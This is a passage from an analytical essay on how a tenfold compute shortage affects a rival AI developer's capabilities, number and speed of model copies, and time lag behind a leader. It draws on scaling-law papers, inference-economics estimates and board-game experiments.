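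Most of the rest seems to come from inventions that are more useful to developers with more compute. The most important is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It needed about 8 times less compute than the type of network it replaced to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The paper concludes that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little.

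If the leader's latest algorithms help more when training uses more compute, a rival with a tenth of the chips gains less from them, and the effective gap after a leak is more than tenfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as long as the developer has enough training compute to use them. A rival already at that limit would gain nothing from the leak until it had more chips.

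The extreme version seems unlikely for a gap of only tenfold. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the result for larger models is an extrapolation that rests mostly on two changes in method. Mertens and his co-authors looked for a similar pattern in their own data. The benefit of extra compute appeared to grow between 2022 and 2025, but by so little that it could have been chance. A rival short of chips would also have good reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, as university researchers do now.

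### Will small developers converge with the leader?

The shrinking gap in percentage points suggests that a leader's advantage might eventually disappear. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that "meek" models, built on a small budget, will approach the performance of the best ones, even if the leader's spending grows exponentially and the small developer's doesn't grow at all.

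They measure a model by its loss, which is a number for how badly it predicts text. Lower is better. Loss falls as training compute *C*, counted in operations, increases:

*L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7*

Even a perfect model could not get its loss below 1.7, because human writing is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

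The argument then compares two developers who both start with $1,000 of training compute. Chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8, for both of them. The small developer goes on spending $1,000, so its effective compute grows about 3.9-fold each year. The leader also spends 3.6 times as much each year as the year before, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold. After *t* years the difference between them is

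*loss gap = 1070 × [(3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]*

where *C₀* is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start, about 10^20 operations. The gap peaks at around 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years the leader has about 340,000 times as much effective compute as the small developer, but the gap has fallen to 0.09. After twenty years it is about 0.01.

A rival that always has a tenth of the leader's compute is in a much better position than this small developer. By the same formula, its loss above the floor is always 43% higher than the leader's, but the absolute gap between them shrinks toward zero as both use more compute.

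The weak point of this argument is its use of loss to compare models. The paper acknowledges that a tiny difference in loss may conceal a large difference in ability. For example, a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict text that involves arithmetic, but only a small fraction of text does. The paper also leaves open whether the argument applies to reinforcement learning, where a model can go beyond imitating human text, or to competition, where an AI can win by steering its opponent into unfamiliar situations.

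Their evidence from real models is mixed. When they compared models by the price of running them, the best cheap models caught up with the best models overall, but when they compared models by size, the gap appeared constant or growing.

### A gap can close on one measure and grow on another

The three authors revised their conclusion a year later in a paper with two colleagues. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that convergence depends on how performance is measured. It again compares two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates, and it considers any measure of performance that rises smoothly with compute, or at least never falls.

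One theorem covers measures with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%. The gap between the two developers on such a measure always closes eventually, because their compute grows without limit and both scores approach the same maximum. The leader gets close to the maximum first and then has little room left to improve.

The other theorem covers measures that have no upper limit and grow reasonably regularly. On these, the gap closes if and only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. Log *C* is roughly the number of digits in the compute figure. With the growth rates from the earlier paper, the leader gains digits about 1.9 times as fast as the small developer, so the gap keeps widening on a measure that rises in step with the number of digits. Taking a second logarithm turns the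 ratio of 1.9 into a constant difference, so the leader stays ahead by a fixed amount on a measure equal to log log *C*.

Very few natural measures without a ceiling grow that slowly. But the same ability can often be measured with a ceiling or without one:

- **Accuracy** on a fixed test can't exceed 100%, so the developers converge.
- **Error rate** can't fall below zero, so the difference between their error rates also vanishes. But someone who runs a dangerous machine may care how many nines of reliability it has, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The number of nines grows roughly in line with log *C*, so on this measure the leader keeps pulling away.
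- **Length of task** has no ceiling. If a task consists of many steps and a single mistake ruins it, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps that a model can complete. The leader's advantage in length grows without limit.

For example, suppose the leader's model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and the rival's in 2%. The leader's model has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and the rival's has an even chance of finishing a 34-step task. If both error rates later fall tenfold, to 0.1% and 0.2%, the difference between them shrinks from one percentage point to a tenth of a point. But the task lengths at which the models have an even chance rise to 693 and 346 steps, so the difference in length grows from 35 steps to 347.

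Task length is also the measure on which the effect of less compute has been estimated most directly. The evaluation group METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. For GPT-4 this was four minutes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family's developer used the same algorithms for all its sizes, so compute was the main difference, much as it would be if the leader's algorithms leaked to a rival. Task length grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454. By that estimate, a rival with a tenth of the compute could handle tasks about 35% as long, or 35 hours if the leader's model could handle 100.

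This estimate rests on only two model families, and most of the task lengths were inferred from other test scores. The benefit of extra compute also seemed to level off for the largest models. The simple theory of steps and errors suggests a smaller gap. If the rival's model makes errors 43% more often, in line with its higher loss, it can do tasks about 70% as long as the leader's. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and questions how useful task lengths are as a measure of capability. I would read the 35% as a sign that having a tenth of the compute shortens the tasks a model can do by much less than a factor of ten.

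Fogelson and his co-authors assume that the rival has a fixed budget, so its share of the leader's compute shrinks towards zero. If the rival instead keeps a constant tenth of the leader's compute, similar mathematics puts the boundary at log *C*, which is more favourable to the rival. Its accuracy still converges with the leader's. It stays a constant number of nines behind in reliability, whereas a developer on a fixed budget would fall further behind. The length of task it can complete stays at the same fraction of the leader's, though the difference in hours keeps growing.

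Both theorems are about the very long run. On a measure with a ceiling, the gap usually widens before it closes, and the theorems don't guarantee that it closes soon enough to matter.

### Which measure fits a contest between AIs?

For some purposes, an AI only has to be good enough. Fogelson and colleagues mention reproducing a known software vulnerability and automating a phishing campaign, where most of the harm may be possible once a model passes a certain level of capability. A measure with a ceiling fits these cases, and small developers should eventually reach that ceiling. Similarly, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger program is no more useful against a human opponent.

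A stronger chess program is still useful against another chess program, and the same would often be true of a leader's superintelligence against a rival's. One AI might regularly beat the other even if both scored 99.9% on every known test. Pilz and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum competition, such as a lawsuit or high-speed trading, a tiny advantage in performance can bring most of the reward.

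Board games provide the cleanest evidence. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AI players of Hex and had them play each other. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess, and a 500-point lead corresponds to winning about 95% of games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports the same pattern for Connect Four and Pentago.

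Jones found that a very simple model gives almost the same results. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with ten times its opponent's compute draws ten of every eleven numbers, so it wins 91% of the time. Perhaps more compute gives a Hex player a larger pool of strategies, and the player with the best strategy wins, though Jones warns that the similar results could be a coincidence.

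The leader and the rival will both eventually beat a human champion every time, so their results against a fixed opponent converge. But when they play each other, a rival that always has a tenth of the leader's compute stays 500 points behind and loses about 95% of the games, however strong they both become. If the rival's compute falls below a tenth of the leader's, it loses even more often.

The leader's advantage ends only when both sides can play perfectly. On a 9×9 board, Jones's program reached perfect play in under three hours on a single consumer graphics card, after which more compute could not improve its play. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so on a large enough board the leader's advantage lasts for a very long time.

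Nobody knows how close to perfect play a superintelligence would be in hacking, persuasion or war. Computer security may have a ceiling, because even the best attacker can't exploit a flaw that isn't there. A rival that could remove every flaw from its systems would be safe from hacking by a leader with ten times the compute. A ceiling is harder to imagine in war, where each side responds to the other's plans and there are far more possible moves than in Hex. The two sides may also need different skills. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a weaker AI could design a toxic agent for which a stronger one can't easily find a cure, so a rival might lose most direct contests and still do terrible damage.

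A rival with a weaker model can partly compensate by using more compute to run it. In the board game Hex, Jones found that an AI player with a tenth of its opponent's training compute could match that opponent by doing about 15 times as much calculation during the game. This would be difficult for a rival that is short of chips, because it would need 15 times as much compute as the leader for every move and has only a tenth as much available.

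## How many fast copies could a rival run?

A rival that steals the leader's weights can run the same model. A shortage of chips limits only how many copies it can run and how fast they work, but the number of copies is hard to estimate. Even for existing models, estimates of how many human workers' jobs one company's AI could do range from about 100,000 to 300 million.

### Counting the copies

The basic calculation is a division:

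*number of copies = compute available for inference ÷ compute per copy*

A language model writes one token at a time. Each token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so the operations a copy needs per second are about twice the number of weights times the number of tokens it writes per second. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and for those models the calculation includes only the weights used.

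Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this formula to GPT-4 by assuming that OpenAI would run the model on the chips that had trained it. Training took about 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10^18 per second. He estimated that GPT-4 had 500 billion weights and so needed 10^12 operations per token, which meant the training chips could generate 3 million tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second for each copy, a generous estimate of one person's thinking, speaking and writing combined, the chips could run 300,000 copies.

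The number of copies a developer can run rises with each generation of models. Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times as many weights on ten times as much data. Training takes 100 times as much compute, but each copy takes only ten times as much to run. If training takes no longer than before, the chips used for training can then run 3 million copies, and another such increase would raise that to 30 million.

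A rival that stole GPT-4 and had a tenth of the chips used to train it could run 30,000 copies. If the rival had instead used those chips to train its own model, for the same length of time and following the same scaling rules, that model would have been about a third the size of GPT-4, and the rival could have run about 95,000 copies. Stealing the weights would therefore give the rival fewer copies, but each would be more capable.

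Other estimates start from the human brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match a brain, given the right software. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for inference around September 2025. At realistic efficiency, those chips could do about 10^25 operations per day, enough to match about 100,000 brains.

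Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's models could write about 19 trillion tokens a day, a figure that combines two rough calculations. The first, based on computing power, is that the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day if GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations for each. The second, based on usage, starts with the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT was probably sending each day. If a message averages 4,000 tokens and other software that calls the model adds another quarter, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day.

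The harder part is deciding how many tokens make a day's work. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. By that standard, OpenAI had 80 million digital workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the number of workers falls to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combines the two standards and estimates a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. These estimates apply only to tasks that GPT-5 can do.

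The methods disagree mainly about what a worker is. Applied to the same chips, they give very different counts:

| What counts as one worker | Workers on OpenAI's 480,000 H100e |
|---|---|
| A brain's worth of computation, 10^15 operations per second | about 100,000 |
| The tokens GPT-5 needs for eight hours of METR's software tasks | 2.4–24 million |
| Davidson's 10 tokens per second, day and night | 22 million |
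| Eight hours of human thought, token for token | 80 million |

With 10^15 operations per second, GPT-5 could write between 1,700 and 10,000 tokens per second, while a person thinks at about eight. Perhaps a brain does a great deal that never turns into words, or perhaps a token from GPT-5 is worth much less than a token of human thought. METR's tasks are some evidence that GPT-5's tokens are worth less, since the model used 3 to 33 times as many as a person would think in the same hour. That still leaves much of the difference unexplained. (The brain-based count is about 70 times smaller than the median of 7 million. Epoch AI gives the factor as 500, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

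Token counts are probably the better guide because they start from what real models do on real chips. But a superintelligence might have far more weights than GPT-5, which would make each token take more computation, or it might need far fewer tokens to finish a job. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports an example of a model needing fewer tokens. On a coding test, Claude Fable 5.2 at its High setting cost an average of $6.72 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 at its Max setting reached nearly the same score for $12.82 per task. Opus's tokens cost half as much, so it presumably used two to four times as many.

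None of this changes the ratio between leader and rival, but it affects whether a tenth of the copies is a useful workforce. A tenth of OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 would have run 700,000 digital workers by the median estimate and 10,000 by the brain-based one. The leading AI labs together employed about 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. So if a superintelligence costs about as much to run as GPT-5, a rival with a tenth of the chips has a large workforce even by the most pessimistic estimate. If it costs a thousand times as much, the rival has between 10 and 700 workers.

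### Why speed is expensive

A count of copies means little without their speed. On real chips, doubling the speed of each copy usually cuts the number a developer can run by much more than the half that the basic formula suggests.

The main reason is memory. To write a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, then read them again for the next token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil 2025) works out how this affects speed and cost. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An H100 chip holds only 80 gigabytes, but if the model fit on one, reading the weights at 3.3 terabytes per second would take about 42 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token would take only 0.14 milliseconds. A chip serving one copy would spend nearly all its time reading weights, and the copy would get 24 tokens per second.

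Developers deal with this by serving many copies together in a batch. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every copy in the batch:

*time per token = the longer of (size of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (arithmetic per token × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed)*

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read its memory. With up to about 300 copies running, the chip finishes the arithmetic before the next weights arrive, so every copy still gets 24 tokens per second. Compute per copy therefore depends on how many copies share the chip, and a copy running alone ties up about 300 times as much hardware as a copy in a full batch.

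Batching reduces the number of chips needed per copy but doesn't make any copy faster. To speed up a copy, a developer has to split the model over several chips so that each chip reads only part of the weights. The chips must then combine their results several times in each layer, and every exchange takes time. Adding chips shortens the reading but lengthens the exchanges, so at some point another chip slows the model down. In a simple version of Erdil's calculation, Llama 3 70B is fastest on 26 H100s, where it generates 234 tokens per second, ten times its speed on one.

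The leader can't use its extra chips to make every copy ten times as fast, because a copy's top speed depends on the type of chip, the design of the model and the software that runs it. A rival with a few hundred of the same chips could therefore run at least a few copies at the same speed.

Near the maximum speed, small gains take many more chips per copy. In Erdil's full model, which uses a reported description of GPT-4's design, 100 H100s run 213 copies at 61 tokens per second each. The fastest possible arrangement uses 460 H100s to run a single copy at 106 tokens per second, which is 74% faster but takes almost a thousand times as many chips per copy. Nobody would serve ordinary customers this way, because a slightly slower arrangement would be far cheaper, but a developer that badly needed one fast answer could do it.

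Several techniques reduce the trade-off. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts a few tokens and the large one checks them all while reading its weights only once, which can double the speed at the same cost per token. Storing each weight in half as many bits cuts the time per token by about 20%. Smaller models are also faster. Speed is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of weights, so a model a quarter of the size runs about twice as fast. These techniques are public, so a rival could use them too, though it might apply them less skillfully than the leader.

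Batching copies together saves less on long tasks. Each copy keeps a record of the text it has read and written so far, called the KV cache, and the chip has to read that record for every new token. Copies can share the weights but generally not these records. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights, a copy working with 100,000 tokens of text has a 36-gigabyte record, and seven such records take longer to read than the weights. Bigger batches then save little more, which is a problem for anyone who wants AI agents to work on the same project for days.

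### One thousand chips, used two ways

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, works through the trade-off for a much larger model. The forecast supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the leading AI company builds a superintelligence by the end of 2027. Dean imagines 1,000 inference chips of the company's own design, each with 100 times the computing capacity of an H100 and 200 times its memory bandwidth. The model has 10 trillion weights at half a byte each, or 5 terabytes.

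Suppose the company wants as many copies as possible. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model. The model's weights take up 5 terabytes and Dean sets aside 1.8 for other purposes. The remaining 11 can hold the records of 440 copies with an average of 20,000 tokens each. For every round of tokens, the chip reads all 16 terabytes of weights and records. At 720 terabytes per second, it can do that 45 times per second.

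If the company wants speed instead, it divides its 1,000 chips into 100 groups of ten, spreads one model over each group, and runs only ten copies on each group. Each group reads 7,200 terabytes per second and needs only about 5.3 terabytes per round, so it completes 1,350 rounds per second.

| | As many copies as possible | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
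| Tokens per second in total | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

Each copy becomes 30 times as fast, but the company can run only 1/440 as many copies, so total output falls to about a fifteenth. Most of the loss comes from reading 5 terabytes of weights to serve only ten copies, when the same read could serve hundreds.

By the same arithmetic, a developer could make a less extreme choice and have very fast copies without giving up nearly all the others. If each group of ten chips served 100 copies, it would read 7.5 terabytes per round and give each copy 960 tokens per second. The company would have 10,000 copies at 71% of the top speed, with almost half the total output of the slow arrangement.

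But the arithmetic leaves out communication between chips. Dean assumes that the links between the ten chips are good enough not to slow them down, while Erdil finds that communication delays are the main limit on speed on Nvidia's chips. Dean's model has 250 layers. With up to four exchanges per layer, a token could require 1,000 exchanges, and at 1,350 tokens per second each exchange would have to finish in less than a microsecond. On H100s, just starting an exchange takes about 7 microseconds, which would limit such a model to around 150 tokens per second without speculative decoding. Chips designed for inference should do much better than H100s, but 1,350 tokens per second seems optimistic for a model of this size.

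### What fast service costs today

AI companies already sell speed as an extra. Anthropic's fast mode is the same model with more compute for each request, according to Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, a product page from a cloud hosting company. The price is a rough clue to how much more. If prices followed costs, a developer that switched a fixed stock of chips to fast mode would keep this fraction of its copies:

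*fraction of copies left = 1 ÷ (price multiple × speed multiple)*

The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that when the fast mode first appeared, for Claude Opus 4.6, customers paid up to six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed. On those terms, a developer that switched all its copies to fast mode could run one for every 15 it ran before. By November 2026, Franzen reports, Claude Fable 5.2 offered up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price, which would let the developer run one for every five.

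The premium has fallen a long way, perhaps partly because of faster chips and better software. But a price also depends on what customers will pay. Anthropic charged $150 per million output tokens for fast mode with Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only $50 with Opus 4.8, and marketing may explain this sudden cut as much as engineering does. Erdil inferred from prices and speeds in 2024 that the value of a token to customers rises with roughly the cube of its speed. If a token that arrives twice as fast is worth eight times as much, companies have plenty of room to charge more for speed than it costs them.

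Specialised chips can run models much faster. In August 2026 the chip company Cerebras began running GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI at up to 750 tokens per second (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*). That is about 90 times the speed of human thought, if people think at 380 words per minute. According to Er, it is 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5 and five times that of Opus 4.8 in fast mode, which implies that they run at about 70 and 150 tokens per second.

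A Cerebras chip takes up an entire silicon wafer and has nearly 6,000 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, but it holds only 44 gigabytes. Dean puts the cost at $2–3 million per chip. His 10-trillion-weight model would fill 114 of them, so the rival would have to spend $230–340 million to run even one copy. Many copies could then share the same weights.

A rival may not need such unusual hardware. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra runs at up to eight times its standard speed on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia sells in large numbers for ordinary AI work. That figure is a best case, and Harris works for Nvidia, just as Er works for Cerebras. Still, large models were running at hundreds of tokens per second in 2026, so the 430 that Dean expects for late 2027 is plausible.

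### A rival with a tenth of the chips

In the last quarter of 2027, Dean's leader has 15 million H100e and uses 6% of that compute to run AI researchers. By then the company has distilled its best model, training a smaller model to imitate it, and the superintelligence has only 2 trillion weights. The company runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second each. Dean's summary instead gives about 1 million copies at 500 words per second each, which is at least twice as much output. The lower estimate is the better one to use because it comes with a table of the chips and model sizes used to calculate it.

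The forecast of computing power has been fairly accurate so far. Dean expected the leader to have an average of 1 million H100e during 2025, and OpenAI grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million over that year. The size of the superintelligence is much more of a guess. If it needed 10 trillion weights, the same chips might produce only a fifth as many tokens.

A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips has 1.5 million H100e. If it steals the weights, has equally good inference hardware and, like the leader, uses 6% of its compute to run copies, it can run 60,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, each as capable and fast as one of the leader's. Since 430 tokens per second is about 50 times the speed of human thought, the rival's copies would think as many words as 3 million people, and the leader's copies as many words as 30 million people.

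The rival could also match the leader's 600,000 copies by using 60% of its chips to run them. That would leave it 0.6 million H100e for other purposes, while the leader would have 14.1 million. The leader's tenfold advantage in total compute would become a more than twentyfold advantage in the compute left over. In Dean's forecast, research experiments alone take 35% of the leader's compute, or about 5 million H100e, which is nearly nine times all that the rival would have left.

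The rival would need less compute for other purposes, though. Dean's leader spends 42% of its compute on training and on generating training data, and a rival that stole the model and didn't try to improve it could skip both. It also wouldn't need to serve customers if someone else funded it. A government project that wanted the AI for defence might use 60% or more of its chips to run copies.

The two sides would then have equal numbers only until the leader chose to run more copies. Dean keeps the leader's share at 6% because a larger AI workforce would run short of compute for experiments. This reasoning applies to AI research, but work such as looking for flaws in software needs few such experiments. If the leader also put 60% of its chips into running copies, it could run up to 6 million copies. The real figure would be lower because the leader would have bought many of those chips for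 training, and they would run copies less efficiently.

The assumption of equal inference hardware favors the rival. The custom chips in Dean's forecast have twice as much memory bandwidth per unit of computing capacity as an H100. Nvidia's B200 has slightly less than an H100, with 2.5 times the computing capacity but only 2.2 times the bandwidth. A rival with only B200s would have a tenth of the leader's H100e but less than a twentieth of its bandwidth. It could run about 26,000 copies, compared with 60,000 on equal hardware, if B200s could reach 430 tokens per second with such a large model. The leader could then run about 23 times as many copies as the rival.

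### What the missing copies would have done

A developer can divide some kinds of work among any number of copies. If the job is to check millions of files for security flaws, 60,000 copies take ten times as long as 600,000. Other work has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the result of the one before, as in a long proof or a negotiation. There the extra copies have nothing to do, and the rival is as quick as the leader. Most projects contain both kinds:

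*time needed = sequential work + parallel work ÷ number of copies*

Suppose a project includes parallel work that would take one copy 6 million days. The leader's copies finish it in 10 days and the rival's in 100. If the project also has 30 days of sequential work, the leader needs 40 days and the rival 130, or about three times as long. If it has 300 days of sequential work, the leader needs 310 days and the rival 400, or only 29% longer. Engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law.

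Nobody knows how much of a superintelligence's work would be sequential. Dean guesses that through 2027 the leader would value more copies and faster copies about equally, and would then slightly prefer speed because each additional copy would add less. If that is right, a tenth of the copies would do considerably more than a tenth of the useful work.

A rival might try to make up for having fewer copies by running them faster. The 1,000 custom chips in Dean's example come to 100,000 H100e, slightly more than 6% of this rival's fleet. If it used them all for a few very fast copies while the leader was running hundreds of thousands of slower ones, its best copies would think faster than any of the leader's. But the leader could match this, or any other arrangement the rival tried, with a tenth of its own inference chips and carry on as before with the rest. On sequential work, the rival can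 at best expect to tie with an alert leader that has equal hardware.

Matching the leader's speed could still help a rival a lot. A rival under attack from the leader's AI has to understand what is happening and respond before the damage spreads, and the speed of its best few copies may matter more than how many it has. Inferior chips would also hurt most in this situation, because a rival whose hardware tops out at 150 tokens per second can't respond as fast as a leader running at 750, however many copies it has.

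Speeding up copies helps less when they spend much of their time waiting. A coding agent, as Harris describes it, alternates between writing and running tools, and each result determines its next step. If the agent spends half of each cycle waiting for tools, writing eight times as fast makes the whole cycle only 1.8 times as fast. Laboratory experiments and factory tests involve much longer waits, so it makes sense to try many ideas at once. This favours the side with more copies, provided it also has the laboratories.

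The leader could also use its surplus to try the same problem many times. If one attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. The advantage is smaller on easier problems. If each attempt has a 90% chance, the rival's single try is nearly as good as the leader's ten. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so ten attempts help less than they would if they were independent, and the leader still has to recognise which answer is right. Having each copy think for longer doesn't always help either. On the coding test that Franzen describes, turning Claude Fable 5.2 up to its Max setting raised the average cost to $44.70 per task, and the model scored lower than at the next setting down, which was cheaper.

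## How many months behind would a rival with fewer chips be?

A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips can still train any model the leader has trained, but about a year later. Chips and algorithms improve fast enough that their combined progress makes up a tenfold difference in about that time.

### From a ratio to a lag

Suppose the leader always has *R* times as many chips as the rival. Each developer's stock of chips grows *g*-fold a year, algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year, and every new algorithm reaches both developers at once. Effective compute then grows *g·a*-fold a year on both sides. The rival reaches the leader's present level once this growth has made up a factor of *R*:

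*lag in years = ln R ÷ ln(g·a)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The lag is also the time the leader itself takes to multiply its effective compute by *R*.

Threefold a year is a reasonable value for both growth rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, and Dean forecast 3.4-fold growth for the leading company. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports slower growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. For algorithms, Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year, and the other estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold when they include every kind of improvement.

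With chips growing threefold a year, the lags in months are:

| Compute ratio | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 8.1 | 3.5 |

The last column describes a software intelligence explosion. At today's pace, with effective compute growing ninefold a year, a thousandfold gain takes a little over three years. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

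Faster progress cuts the rival's lag from 12.6 months to 3.5, but the leader still has ten times as much compute. When the rival matches one of the leader's models after 3.5 months, it can run only a tenth as many copies as the leader could that day. By then, the leader's effective compute has also grown another tenfold, which used to take about a year.

Slower growth, which Epoch AI considers possible once the top labs use much of the world's compute, would lengthen the lag. If *g* fell to 1.5 while algorithms kept improving threefold, a tenfold ratio would mean a lag of 18 months, or 25 months if neither side got any more chips. So a general chip shortage would put the rival further behind in time even if it hit both sides equally.

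Real rivals have done better than the formula predicts. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By the formula, each of them should be more than a year behind. But in October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, was only 6–7 months behind the best closed models.

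One likely reason is that followers distill the leaders' models by training on their outputs. Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold. If it made the rival's compute three times as effective, the gap would be equivalent to a 3.3-fold one and the lag would be 6.6 months. The close match may be a coincidence, since faster progress in algorithms would also shorten the lag, and cyber capability is only one skill. A leader that kept its superintelligence to itself would deny rivals these outputs.

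### Secrets that spread late

New algorithms rarely reach everyone at once. If they take *d* years to reach the rival, its algorithms are always *d* years old and therefore less efficient by a factor of *a^d*. The effective gap is *R × a^d*, and the lag becomes

*lag in years = (ln R + d·ln a) ÷ ln(g·a)*

The first term in the brackets comes from chips and the second from secrecy. The next table gives both terms for a rival that has a tenth of the leader's chips and learns each algorithm six months late, again with chips growing threefold a year. Lags are in months and rounded.

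| Algorithms improve each year | Lag due to chips | Lag due to secrecy | Total lag | Effective gap at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12.6 | 3.0 | 15.6 | 17-fold |
| 10-fold | 8.1 | 4.1 | 12.2 | 32-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 3.5 | 5.2 | 8.6 | 316-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1.9 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 10,000-fold |

As progress speeds up, the total lag approaches the six-month delay before the rival learns of the leader's inventions. By then the leader's advantage consists almost entirely of recent inventions, so when the rival learns of them matters more than how many chips it has. Chips and secrecy contribute equally to the lag when algorithms improve during the delay by a factor of *R*, the ratio of the leader's chips to the rival's. With a tenfold ratio and a six-month delay, algorithms would have to improve 100-fold a year for the two to be equal.

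Between the table's first and last rows, the rival's lag in months halves, but its effective compute falls from a seventeenth of the leader's to a ten-thousandth. Looking only at the lag would therefore give the false impression that the race was getting closer.

The delay is hard to estimate. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that AI companies constantly pick up each other's methods from published papers, conversations with the models and researchers they hire away. It says this is why all the big American and Chinese companies are within about a year of each other. Epoch AI cites a small team of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months.

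Faster AI research might not shorten these delays, since an employee would still take months to change jobs. But a thief with lasting access to the leader's computers could have each new algorithm within hours. The AI Futures Project doubts that strict security would last, because many researchers would quit if they had to work on a military base without their phones. These departures would presumably matter less to a leader whose researchers were mostly AIs.

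The same arithmetic applies to an improvement that one company keeps secret. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading companies regularly find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes twice as much, and very occasionally ten times as much. At today's pace, a rival without the improvement is one month behind in the first case, four in the second and almost 13 in the third. A tenfold improvement can therefore set a rival back as far as having a tenth of the chips, at least until the secret leaks.

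### The time it takes to train

The formulas treat a better algorithm as if it immediately produced a better model. In fact the rival has to train that model first, which takes time even with plenty of chips:

*training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each × utilization)*

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision often used for training. Dean assumes that developers achieve 40% of that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes 145 days on 100,000 H100s and 1,447 days, or almost four years, on 10,000.

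Suppose the algorithms leak on the day the leader finishes this run. A rival with a tenth of the chips would need four years to train the model if it started immediately, so it would do better to wait. After a year, it will have three times as many chips, and better algorithms will have cut the necessary operations to a third. The run then takes 161 days, and the rival has its model 17 months after the leak. A rival with as many chips as the leader could start at once and finish in 5 months. The shortage of chips therefore adds about 12.5 months, as the first formula predicts.

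Very fast progress shortens the training time as well. If algorithms improve 1,000-fold a year and keep leaking, the rival does best to wait about five months and then train for six weeks, which gives it a model 6.7 months after the leak. A rival with as many chips as the leader would still need 3.2 months, so nearly half of the delay doesn't come from having fewer chips.

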